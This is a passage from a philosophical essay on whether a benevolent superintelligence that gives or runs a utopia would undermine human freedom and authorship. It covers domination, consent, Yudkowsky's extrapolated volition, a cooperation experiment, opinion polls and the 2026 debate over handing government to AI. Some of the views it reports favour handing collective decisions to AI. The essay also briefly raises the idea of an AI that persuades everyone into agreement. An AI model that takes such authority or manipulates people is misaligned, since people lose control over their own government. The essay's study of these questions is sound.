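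Luck therefore keeps the second and third premises and gives up the first, at least if it means that people should want as much freedom as possible. Sparrow can keep all three, but he must either accept that God's existence would be bad for human freedom and that people should not want it, or find a difference between God and a superintelligence that exempts God from the third premise. He could say that people make AI and can decide not to, whereas nobody can decide whether God exists. That would be a good reason to campaign only against AI, but it would not show that God's power over people was less complete.

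The example of the aliens shows that a power nobody can check may be worth having when people are about to do something terrible to others. To defend a gifted utopia, Luck also needs to show that people are better off with a master in matters that concern only themselves, and the example doesn't show that. A republican might add that people could pass laws against attacking aliens and appoint courts to enforce them, but this would fail if everyone in the courts had become decadent too.

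Sparrow and Luck are also closer than they appear. Both count the loss of freedom as a cost, and they disagree about how often something else could outweigh it. Sparrow concedes that people perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, so he can't think that freedom outweighs everything else. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce people's freedom.

### Is domination everywhere?

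Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible for anyone who lives with other people. Suppose a slave has three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two could. One master is hostile and the others are kind. The slave clearly depends on the goodwill of the kind ones, since either could join the hostile one. If all three become kind, he still depends on their goodwill, because two of them might change their minds. Everyone has neighbours who could together overpower them, so if the slave isn't free, neither is anyone else.

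Republicans seem unable to deny that groups have this kind of power, because they rely on it to control the state. Citizens can restrain a government only by acting together. If they can do this, Simpson argues, they can also gang up on any one citizen. If they can't, the state dominates everyone. Simpson thinks that people's freedom therefore depends partly on one another's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that a group needs more than strength and ill will to dominate someone. Suppose a woman runs through a park every evening, and two of her neighbours would each like to attack her but could succeed only together. If they don't know this about each other, or have no obvious plan, they can't attack her and so don't dominate her. But when a Black man enters a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century, everyone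 there knows that if one customer tells him to leave, the others will help force him out. The customers therefore have power over him even if none of them says anything.

Citizens may likewise know how to resist a government together without having any plan for persecuting one person. Pettit compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This seems right about large groups of strangers, but it is less satisfying about the three masters, who could easily agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit allow that the slave may already have good reason to fear the masters, but say that they don't dominate him until they are ready to act together, which oddly makes his freedom depend on whether they have agreed on a plan yet.

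If Simpson is right, people in the built world are also at one another's mercy, and a kind giver makes their situation worse only in degree. Lovett and Pettit's reply would restore a sharp difference between the two worlds, because a single giver can interfere without anyone's help. Even if the giver were millions of copies of one AI, like those Amodei imagined, the copies would presumably know one another's aims and could agree on a plan almost at once.

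The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a different criticism, that republicans worry about mere possibilities instead of how people actually treat one another. Pettit answers that a master's power is an actual fact about him, even if he never uses it. Someone may one day build an AI able to overrule every parliament, but that possibility doesn't give anybody a master today. If the AI already exists, people have a master, even if it is no more likely to interfere than one that hasn't been built.

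Kolodny thinks people's real objection is to inferiority, or ranking below another person. Power creates this kind of inferiority only if the stronger person uses or welcomes that power, or the weaker person submits to it. Pettit's counterexample is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted this power, the complaint Kolodny describes could disappear without any change in the law. Pettit thinks Nora would still need the law to change.

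Kolodny also holds that people can be inferior only to other human beings. On that view, a kind AI could not make anyone its inferior, but the engineers who controlled it could. We could therefore ask readers to compare two gifted utopias, one run by a kind AI and the other by a kind committee of engineers with exactly the same power. A reader who minds only the committee is probably objecting to inferiority, while Pettit's theory gives no reason to treat the two differently.

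One can also doubt that an AI can be a master at all. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no wills of their own, leave officials less discretion, and don't get hungry or proud. But Sparks and Jayaram say this works only under the right conditions. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, for example, customers need some way to challenge the decisions, or the algorithm may simply carry out the wishes of whoever designed it.

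Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already dominate people, because the algorithms and the companies that own them can influence what people think and how they vote without having to answer for it. For example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring may have to browse in private so that advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Here it makes more sense to regard the company, rather than the algorithm, as the master.

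A benevolent giver that decides what would be good for people seems to have a will in every relevant sense. The argument about algorithms better fits a simpler machine, such as a device that enforces a fixed list of laws and cannot make exceptions. If the giver left such a device behind, nobody could please or offend it, so people would have no master dominating them. But they would have lost control, because they could not change their laws.

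### Giving the builders a master

If domination explains the objection to a gifted utopia, the objection should disappear with a departed giver. But so would an objection to dependence.

To tell the two apart, we need a world with a master but no gift. Suppose people build their own utopia over three centuries. On the day they finish, a visitor as powerful as the giver settles among them. It does nothing for them and will certainly never interfere. They don't need the visitor, but they now live as they do only because it lets them. If the objection was to domination, it should apply here too.

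A reader can compare each of these worlds with a built world that has no master.

| World left by a departed giver | Built world with a powerful visitor | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | Worse | Domination |
| Worse | No worse | Something about the world's origin, perhaps authorship |
| Worse | Worse | Domination and something about origin |
| No worse | No worse | Neither by itself |

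A reader who objects only to the visitor has no complaint about who made the world, at least when nobody in it has a master. Sparrow's argument supports this, because it does not include any premise about who made the world that people live in. By that argument, people with a master would be like pets even if they had built their world themselves.

A reader who objects only to the departed giver's world may care about authorship, or may dislike that nobody agreed to the gift. Someone who objects to both worlds has at least two complaints, and only the complaint about the departed giver's world could be about authorship.

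Someone might accept both of these worlds but still dislike a gifted utopia whose giver stays. Perhaps people feel indebted to a giver, and it is uncomfortable to owe a great deal to someone who could take everything back. They would not feel indebted to the visitor, which gave them nothing. A world's origin would then matter because it created a debt, even if authorship had no value of its own.

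The visitor may remind readers of an invader, so the story should make it a shipwrecked visitor who can't go home. The story should also guarantee that the visitor will never interfere, even though it could. If it couldn't interfere, it would have no power, and there would be no domination left to test.

The visitor arrives only after the work is finished, so it can't affect who did the building. We could instead suppose that it had been there in secret from the beginning, able to stop the builders at any time but certain never to do so. According to Pettit's theory, it dominated them for all three centuries, although they never knew. Yet they dug every well and argued over every law, and the visitor played no part. Someone who denies that they authored their world must think that authorship requires having no master. It seems more natural to say that they authored it all along and were lucky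 that the visitor left them alone.

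## Gifts that are requested, accepted or imposed

Someone who thinks less of the departed giver's world may object only because nobody agreed to it. To test this, we can vary how people came to receive that world while having the giver deliver the same cures, courts and laws before it departs.

The giver might steer events in secret, so that people find out only after it has gone. It might announce its plans and carry them out without asking. Or it might describe the whole world to people in advance and go ahead only if they agree. People could also approach the giver first and ask it to make things good. Or they could spend ten years writing a specification that settles every major law and institution, which the giver then follows exactly.

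### Permitting a world and authoring it

A reader who objects to a secret gift but not to an announced one is objecting to deception. Waiting for people to accept the gift changes more than announcing it does, because the giver then doesn't override anyone who accepts. A reader whose objection ends there was objecting to the giver's conduct, not to the giver's authorship, since the giver still designed and made everything.

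People who accept a finished offer permit the result without authoring it. People who ask for a good world also only give permission, even though the idea came from them, because a benevolent giver would have made things good anyway. Like a patient who says "make me better" without choosing her treatment, they leave the choice of how to do it to someone else.

People begin to author the result when their request settles something the giver would otherwise have decided. "Make things good, but let every town run its own schools" settles one such question, and the ten-year specification settles thousands. Since the world is the same in every version, the giver would have picked the same laws by itself. People still decided the laws, because the giver would have followed a different specification just as faithfully. How far instructions make someone the author of work others carry out is a wider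 question that also arises for an architect and her builders.

Information theory offers a rough measure of how much people decide. A yes or no carries one bit. A choice among a thousand finished utopias carries about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a specification that answers 5,000 independent yes-or-no questions carries up to 5,000. The measure doesn't reflect how important a decision is or how much thought went into it. Deciding whether to have an army counts the same as deciding what colour to paint the postboxes, and people who answered all 5,000 questions by tossing coins would send the giver just as many bits, though it would be odd to call them authors of the result.

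Writing a specification also takes years of argument, so a reader who prefers that version may be admiring the effort. A fairer comparison would use a people that argues for ten years about whether to accept a finished offer and then does. The story should also say that the world suits both peoples equally well, because readers will probably assume that people like what they asked for.

### Getting an answer from eight billion people

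Humanity has no obvious way of saying yes to a gift, though it is easy to write "people say yes" in a story. Requiring unanimity would protect every dissenter, including Zhou, who has publicly refused his consent, but it would make acceptance practically impossible. If only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and a single refusal would block the gift. Patients who wanted the cure would then go without it, and nobody would have asked for their consent. The giver could let dissenters skip a medicine, but it could hardly exempt them from world peace.

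Babies can't consent, so even unanimous acceptance of a gift requires someone to speak for them. Nobody can ask people who have not been born, some of whom will exist only if the gift is accepted. But nobody asked future people about the constitutions that human beings wrote either, so this objection is not specific to gifts.

Under majority rule, 49 per cent of people could receive a world they voted against. Losing an ordinary election is tolerable partly because the losers may win the next one. Losing a vote on the gift would be tolerable for the same reason if people could undo it later, which would also let later generations decide for themselves. For a permanent gift, it would be reasonable to demand much more than a bare majority.

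In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out a further problem with deciding detailed requests by majority vote. Suppose five people vote separately on three clauses of the specification.

| Clause | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish armies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abolish inheritance | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban alcohol | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

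If five people vote separately on the three clauses of a request, each clause can pass by three votes to two even though three of the voters each oppose two of the clauses. Most of the voters would then dislike most of what they had jointly requested. A final vote on the whole package might stop it, but people would then again be accepting or refusing a finished offer.

Representatives could notice such problems and bargain over them. They could also study the offer for years, and some could be assigned to speak for children or later generations. But many people live under governments they did not choose, and no parliament has a mandate to accept a new civilisation. A few hundred delegates would also do nearly all the authoring, though this may matter less than it seems, because delegates wrote most of the laws in the built world too.

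### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

A giver could work out what people would want if they were better informed, instead of asking them what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that the first superintelligent AI should do this. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

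The AI would do the same for all of humanity on much harder questions. It would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

Yudkowsky calls the gap between people and their extrapolated wishes "distance". Fred would accept box B as soon as someone explained, so the distance is short. It would be medium if he needed years of education and argument first, and long if the wish would baffle him. Yudkowsky thinks that humans should not go beyond short distances on a friend's behalf, and that Fred's decision should stand if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky allows the AI to go further because he thinks it could predict people more reliably than humans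 can and would lack the human urge to meddle.

The scheme measures agreement by how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as by how many people hold them. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules before finishing the essay, and demoted them to arrangements that people might adopt later. He meant the whole scheme only as a starting point. The AI would first find out what people would want to replace it with, and he expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough.

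Yudkowsky's proposal gives dissenters little protection. He concedes that the extrapolated wishes of 80 per cent of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, both because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone and because he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome, but the judge could only approve it or switch the AI off.

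A judge could also fail future people by being too cautious. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake. He doesn't think the past should simply have a veto over the future, but he also doesn't want to start the AI without checks.

The proposal does better with people who cannot understand the offer. Yudkowsky worries that a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated alone, might never include becoming an adult. He therefore lets everyone's extrapolated wishes settle what should happen to infants and to people with Alzheimer's disease. Doctors do something like this when they consider what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask her. If she is awake and refuses surgery, the fact that a wiser version of her would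 have agreed is a much weaker reason to operate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly objected that imaginary social contracts are not contracts at all.

Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, objected that the AI's help would still be an alien "gift". Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and their donors were human and intended the result, so in an abstract way humanity would be solving its own problems. This argument proves too much, because it would apply equally if a few dozen programmers built an AI that imposed their own favourite utopia on everyone else.

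In a mailing-list message that June, Yudkowsky answered that the AI is an approximation of humanity's volition, not something that consults it, so the volition itself is acting. But suppose a woman knows her brother so well that she can always predict his vote, and one year she fills in his ballot for him. The ballot shows what he would have chosen, but he still hasn't voted. Likewise, the arguments that would have changed people's minds never take place under Yudkowsky's scheme, except perhaps inside the AI's model. In the "long reflection" that Forethought describes, by contrast, people first make the world safe and then debate for themselves what the best society would be.

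We can test how much this difference matters by supposing that the giver predicts, clause by clause, the specification people would have written after ten years. The giver could deliver it at once or wait while people write it. A reader who finds these options equally good wants the gift to fit what people would want on reflection, while one who prefers waiting wants people to do the reflecting and choosing.

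People's wishes might also never converge under extrapolation, a possibility that LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the main problems with the proposal. This would be partly good news for someone who values authorship, because the AI would have to leave the disputed questions to people.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

People may behave differently under a rule if they chose it themselves. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested this with 276 students at Brown University, who played a game in groups of four. In each round, a student met a random member of the group, and each of the two chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated they got 50 points each, and if neither did they got 40 each. If only one cooperated, that student got 10 and the one who defected got 60. Defecting always earned a student more points, and by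 the tenth round only 7 per cent still cooperated.

The students then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a student earns more by cooperating if the other player cooperates, but still earns more by defecting if the other player defects. A computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and then played ten more rounds.

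In the first of these rounds, 72 per cent of students cooperated if their group had chosen the fine, and 50 per cent if the computer had imposed it. But a group that chooses a fine contains more people who want one, and they may be more cooperative anyway. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way. The computer decided at random whether to count the votes, so students who voted for the fine should be similar on average whether or not their votes were counted.

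| Cooperated in the first round | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The top row is based on only 55 and 33 students, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.009). Among students who had voted for the fine, the difference lasted all ten rounds. Overall, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this difference to the fine itself, about a quarter to having chosen it, and 8 per cent to differences between the groups' members.

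People who win a vote also learn that others in the group want the fine, which might make them more trusting. To check this, the researchers ran the game with another 148 students. This time the computer usually imposed the fine, and it told some groups that at least two members had voted for it. Among supporters of the fine in those groups, 62.5 per cent cooperated, well below 82 per cent. The researchers estimate that this information explains only about a fifth of the original effect.

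However, the effect may not be universal. Among supporters with high scores in a school maths test, about 77 per cent cooperated whether the group or the computer had introduced the fine. Among those with lower scores, 86 per cent cooperated when the group had introduced it and 38 per cent when the computer had. These groups are small, so the figures may be unreliable, but they make it harder to treat the result as a general fact about how people feel about their own laws.

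The experiment mainly points to a confound in comparing the two utopias. If people keep laws better when they have chosen them, a requested world will work better than an imposed one with the same laws. We therefore have to stipulate that people obey the laws equally well in both. Greater cooperation is also a practical benefit, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing has final value.

Dal Bó and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their results, which come from groups of four students, apply to states or nations. Each student had about a three-in-eight chance of deciding the result if the computer counted the votes. If a civilisation of six billion adults voted, one person's chance would be about one in 100,000 even if everyone else tossed a coin, and far smaller if opinion leaned slightly to one side. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in Dal Bó and colleagues'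 data with a new method but found none in a work task where nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Perhaps choosing a rule matters only when people have to rely on one another, as they do in any society.

The students also had nobody to resent, because a computer imposed the fine at random. A benevolent giver would have views about what was good for people, which might make them cooperate with it either more or less. The students could only accept or reject a single rule, so the experiment didn't test requests.

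The experiment does bear on whether voters would understand an offer. About 47 per cent of the students voted against the fine, and those with higher maths scores were more likely to support it. In a later review, Dal Bó describes another experiment in which support for efficient rules seemed to depend on how well people understood the situation. A plan for a whole civilisation would be much harder to understand than a fine of 12 points.

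### What the public wants from superintelligence

No country has held a vote on superintelligence, so polls come closest to showing what the public wants. The recent polls described here are all American, and Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 adults, who first read a description of superintelligence, which the poll calls superhuman AI. Two-thirds thought creating abundance was a good reason to build it, and 58 per cent said the same about ending disease, ageing and death.

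Even so, 64 per cent did not want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent said never and 34 per cent said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. More than half of those opposed would apparently drop their objection if they believed a guarantee of control and safety. The other 30 per cent might care about authorship, or they might doubt that anyone could give such a guarantee.

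The poll question closest to authorship was about AI replacing human decision-making, which 65 per cent of respondents considered a good reason not to build AI. Almost the same share, 66 per cent, said this about human extinction. But someone could dislike being replaced because AI would decide badly, or because people could not overrule it.

Polls in 2026 had similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that about eight in ten of the 2,140 adults polled wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of likely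 voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. All three polls concern present control, which people in the given utopia already have.

The answers also depend on the question. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute measured support for government oversight at 59 to 78 per cent, depending on how it framed the choice. Fathom's *AI Governance* adds that ordinary polls tend to find easy agreement and reveal little about what people would give up. If a poll about superintelligence doesn't mention the cures people might have to wait for, its results are a poor guide to whether they would refuse the gift.

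The public statement that Transformer covers, released with the 2025 poll, treats consent as separate from safety. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". If both conditions were met, people would have permitted superintelligence, but they might still have no part in deciding what it did.

### Who should choose an AI's values

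When asked who should decide about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette's respondents favoured scientific organisations and government regulators. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether moral experts or everyone affected should choose the values an AI follows. Some arguments for democracy are about results. People may know their own interests best, and large groups can be surprisingly accurate. If 10,001 voters each have an independent 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But real voters influence one another, and the same mathematics could apply to a large panel of experts.

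The other arguments would hold even if experts chose equally well. Suppose someone's AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. If the designers could prove this, they might be justified in imposing the rule. But thoughtful people disagree about such things, so nobody can prove it conclusively. Proponents hope that a fair vote could justify the rule instead.

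Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. Its defenders have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid the problem without such a procedure. They raise difficulties for every step. A customer who can use another assistant, or walk to the butcher, isn't being coerced. A vote also needs rules, such as giving everyone an equal say, and people who reject those rules may reject the result. If the procedure includes only values that everyone accepts, they may be too few to guide an AI. And experts could prevent coercion without a vote by making sure that people can always choose among AIs with different values.

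They conclude that some mixture of expert judgement and public participation may work best. The argument from coercion is much stronger for a giver that stays and runs the only courts than for a shopping assistant, because people have no other courts to turn to. It is weaker if the giver has left and people can repeal its laws the next day. In either case, the argument supports giving people a say in the rules that bind them, and they could have that say by voting on a list written by experts.

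## Free individuals who no longer govern themselves together

People who vote on an experts' list still make a decision together. Suppose an AI makes that decision too, but leaves everyone in full charge of their own lives. A woman can train as a baker, leave her church, marry whom she likes and publish articles criticising the tram timetable. But the AI sets the timetable, along with the taxes, the school curriculum and the criminal law, and it does so at least as well as any parliament could. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a similar civilisation, without scarcity, in which benevolent AIs govern and people live well in their care. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future.

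Imagine a second world with the same laws and trams, where citizens settle public questions by arguing and voting, and do it as well as the AI does in the first. Individuals are equally free in both worlds. To keep loss of control out of the comparison, suppose that people in the first world can take any decision back from the AI whenever they like, but never do. Unlike the built and given worlds, these two differ in the present, because only people in the second govern themselves.

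It is hard to take away collective self-government and leave private freedom intact, because many private plans depend on public decisions. For example, nobody can choose alone to live in a town without cars. The AI could find out how many residents want one and ban cars wherever enough of them do. They would get the same town, but without the year of meetings in which a shopkeeper changes her mind and a man in a wheelchair wins an exemption. It isn't obvious that they would miss the meetings. The AI also takes political careers away from people who want them, but that is an individual loss, like Lee Sedol's, so it is better to ask what people who never wanted office would lose.

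The AI's competence doesn't matter when no answer is best. Suppose a town can flood a valley to make a lake or keep the orchards there. The AI finds that neither option is better, and that residents would grow equally fond of either. It can toss a coin, or the residents can decide. Readers who are happy with the coin toss want public decisions to be good, but those who think the residents should choose want something else, which may well be authorship. Supporters of AI government could concede this point without giving up much, by leaving all such questions to people.

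### The handover debate of 2026

In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander defended giving AIs this kind of authority. Parekh explains that Alexander separates two ideas critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans as the rulers of Earth, even at humanity's expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think AIs in control may serve those interests best if they are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the aims people intend. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

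On this view the state is rather like a water company. Customers lose nothing by switching to a better supplier, and few of them mind that they never voted on the water pressure. Someone who thinks of government this way will see no loss in the world with the AI's trams.

Parekh lists five arrangements from the essay, starting with the one closest to human rule. Most of their names come from politics, and the usual meanings suggest what people would keep.

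| Arrangement | What the name suggests | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | A guardian like the Turkish army, which several times removed elected governments in the name of Atatürk's principles | Everything, until they crossed one of the guardian's lines |
| President Claude | An AI at the head of the executive | The laws, and perhaps who is president next |
| Parliament of Angels | Several AIs that debate and legislate | At most, who sits in the parliament |
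| Night Watchman | A minimal state that prevents violence, theft and fraud | Everything else |
| God | An AI that arranges the world as it sees fit | Whatever it leaves to them |

The order of these arrangements is debatable. A night watchman would leave people far more to decide than a parliament of AIs would, though perhaps people could never dismiss the watchman. All three would have power over people, so someone who could accept the guardian and the watchman but not the parliament probably cares about who writes the laws. For the last arrangement, Alexander proposes that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this arrangement.

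Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The figure is a rough impression, as Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before her essay appeared. Not all supporters are enthusiastic. An employee of one big AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that handover was much better than everyone dying.

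Teslo thinks even the happy versions leave little room for self-determination. People would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She struggles to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such a civilisation. She also worries that people would no longer be useful to one another. That is a separate loss, because people could still work as nurses and carpenters in a country governed by an AI, or govern themselves with no work left to do.

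Zhou wrote shortly before his daughter was born, and he does not want her to be swept up in a future "of someone else's design". His main argument is that every person and every group is a coalition of wills competing for control. If so, nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky described it, to hand over to a machine. He also complains that he keeps hearing one AI's style in videos, emails and conference talks, where he used to hear many voices.

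But if a people has no single will, it is harder to see how it could author anything. Zhou's argument works better if the wrestling itself is what matters. People would then shape their common life by taking part in a debate that never quite ends, and an AI that settled every public question, however fairly, would end it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but he thinks its opponents have no workable alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that every other plan he knows is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want handover, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that a solution will turn up. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in charge by monitoring AIs and making sure that aligned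 ones stay ahead of misaligned ones. Even this would require a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

An OpenAI employee who writes as roon suggests how handover could happen without anyone choosing it. He says organisations that bet on AI have tended to do best, so whatever their original goals, they end up handing more and more of themselves over to it. This argument and Mowshowitz's are both about what is feasible, and a handover that can't be avoided could still be a loss, just as losing a leg is a loss for a patient who has no choice.

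### Amodei's disavowal

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at AI companies were pushing back against the view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this would put people on a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that his essays constantly argue for putting AI under legitimate democratic processes (quoted in Lovely 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*).

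Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a handoff. Lovely cites an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He also argues that a company trying to replace people with machines can't be democratic, whatever its chief executive says, because nobody voted for the project.

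Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the AI companies, sides with Amodei on the narrow point. He says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 slide, which he doubts the company had fully approved.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Axios described a view about *some* decision-making power, and Mowshowitz points out that anyone who lets an AI write code has already given some away. Amodei denied wanting to surrender free will. Handover falls between giving up some decisions and surrendering free will, and a person could support it while wanting everyone to keep their free will. But Amodei also said that democratic processes should govern AI, which is hard to reconcile with wanting AI to govern people. Brown's expectation doesn't change this, because he was speaking for himself and expecting something is different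 from wanting it. Williams and Lovely have a stronger case if they mean that Amodei's plans may lead to handover whether or not he wants it.

### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill considers much the same arrangement at the start of the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thinks the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed is badly mistaken. The despot would also have to be all-seeing, because he would need accurate reports on every branch of government in every district and would have to pick honest and able people to run them all. Mill doubts that anyone could do this, but he supposes for the sake of argument that someone can.

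Mill says the result would be one man of superhuman mental activity managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Few people think hard about a question when their conclusions will make no difference. Some scholars might keep thinking for the love of it, but everyone else would turn to their private business and amusements. Their sympathies would narrow too, since people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. He contrasts this with jury service and parish office, which make ordinary people weigh interests other than their own.

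He also considers a despot who allows a free press and open debate. Sooner or later, public opinion will turn against something the despot wants to do. If the despot gives way, he is no longer a despot but a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he has to silence his critics or govern despite their opposition. A very persuasive AI might avoid this dilemma by persuading everyone to agree with it, but that possibility is not reassuring.

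Mill argues mostly from what a form of government does to its citizens' character, so we can test his argument by holding their character fixed. Suppose that people under the AI remain as curious and public-spirited as any voters, because they run choirs, lifeboats and football clubs and argue in all of them. Mill's main argument then no longer applies. The contrast with real democracies is smaller than he hoped, though readers may find this supposition hard to believe. Many voters know little about policy, probably for the reason Mill gives, which is that their conclusions make almost no difference.

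Mill, who worked for the East India Company for decades, accepted despotism for peoples he thought unready for self-government, provided that it improved them. Few philosophers would defend that exception now, but it follows naturally from his argument. If government by the people is best because it improves them, then government by an AI that was better than any parliament at making people thoughtful and brave would be better still.

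### Equal standing

Being denied a vote that others have is insulting, even to someone who would never use it. The women who campaigned for suffrage wanted better laws, but they also objected to a system that ranked their judgement below their husbands'. Some philosophers, including Kolodny, defend democracy mainly on grounds like these. If everyone has an equal say, the power to make laws doesn't put anyone above anyone else.

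When an AI makes every public decision, nobody has a vote, so no citizen ranks below another. The AI treats everyone's political judgement as unnecessary, but this doesn't rank some citizens below others, just as a doctor who works out the right dose without polling her patients doesn't rank some of them below others. Unless some group of people controls the AI, arguments from equal standing give little reason to object to it.

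Equal standing can even conflict with authorship. Suppose the AI hands a tenth of its decisions back to human beings, but only to one family, which makes them as well as the AI did. People would then govern more of their common life, yet nearly everyone would think the change was for the worse. Those who say that AI rule is wrong because it denies people a vote might mind less if nobody had ever had one.

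### Being a joint author of the law

The Allies occupied western Germany after the Second World War. Suppose they had annexed it permanently and governed it justly, giving Germans the same rights and services that Germans later gave themselves. Many people would say this would still have wronged the Germans, and neither the Germans' characters nor their equality with one another seems to explain why.

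In *The Value of Self-Determination*, the political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in being able to see the institutions that coerce them as their own joint work, reflecting priorities they share. Citizens who can't see their government this way are alienated from it, even if it is just. A citizen who loses a vote need not be alienated, because she may still be committed to making decisions with her fellow citizens by voting.

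An AI might provide part of what Stilz describes. It could learn which priorities people shared and govern by them so faithfully that citizens recognised their own values in every law. This would solve the problem of alienation, but citizens might still not have made any of the laws themselves.

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022), Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl defend the traditional idea that citizens of a democracy are autonomous because they author their political affairs. Sceptics reply that autonomy means that things are up to oneself, and that no election is up to any one voter. Lovett and Zuehl answer that people can jointly author something by taking part in what a group intentionally does together. Two friends who write a song together are both its authors, although neither could have dictated it to the other.

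If they are right, the world with the AI's trams lacks something that better decisions could never replace, because its citizens don't make their laws together. This would also explain why residents might want to choose between the lake and the orchards themselves instead of leaving the choice to a coin toss.

The account fits some groups better than others. Joint action seems to require people to share at least the aim of deciding together, and it is doubtful whether a citizen who wants her region to secede has it. Humanity as a whole has no legislature and does very little together on purpose. Its history looks more like the history of English, which its speakers shaped without planning to, than like the writing of a statute. People might therefore lose more joint authorship by handing a town council to an AI than by handing over matters that humanity has never managed to decide together.

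### One vote among billions

A sceptic can say that nobody loses much by giving up a vote that had, at best, about a one in 100,000 chance of deciding a world election. On this view, people who had so little influence could hardly complain that the AI had taken away their authorship of the world.

Voters might deserve some credit even when they aren't decisive. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that allows for this:

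responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

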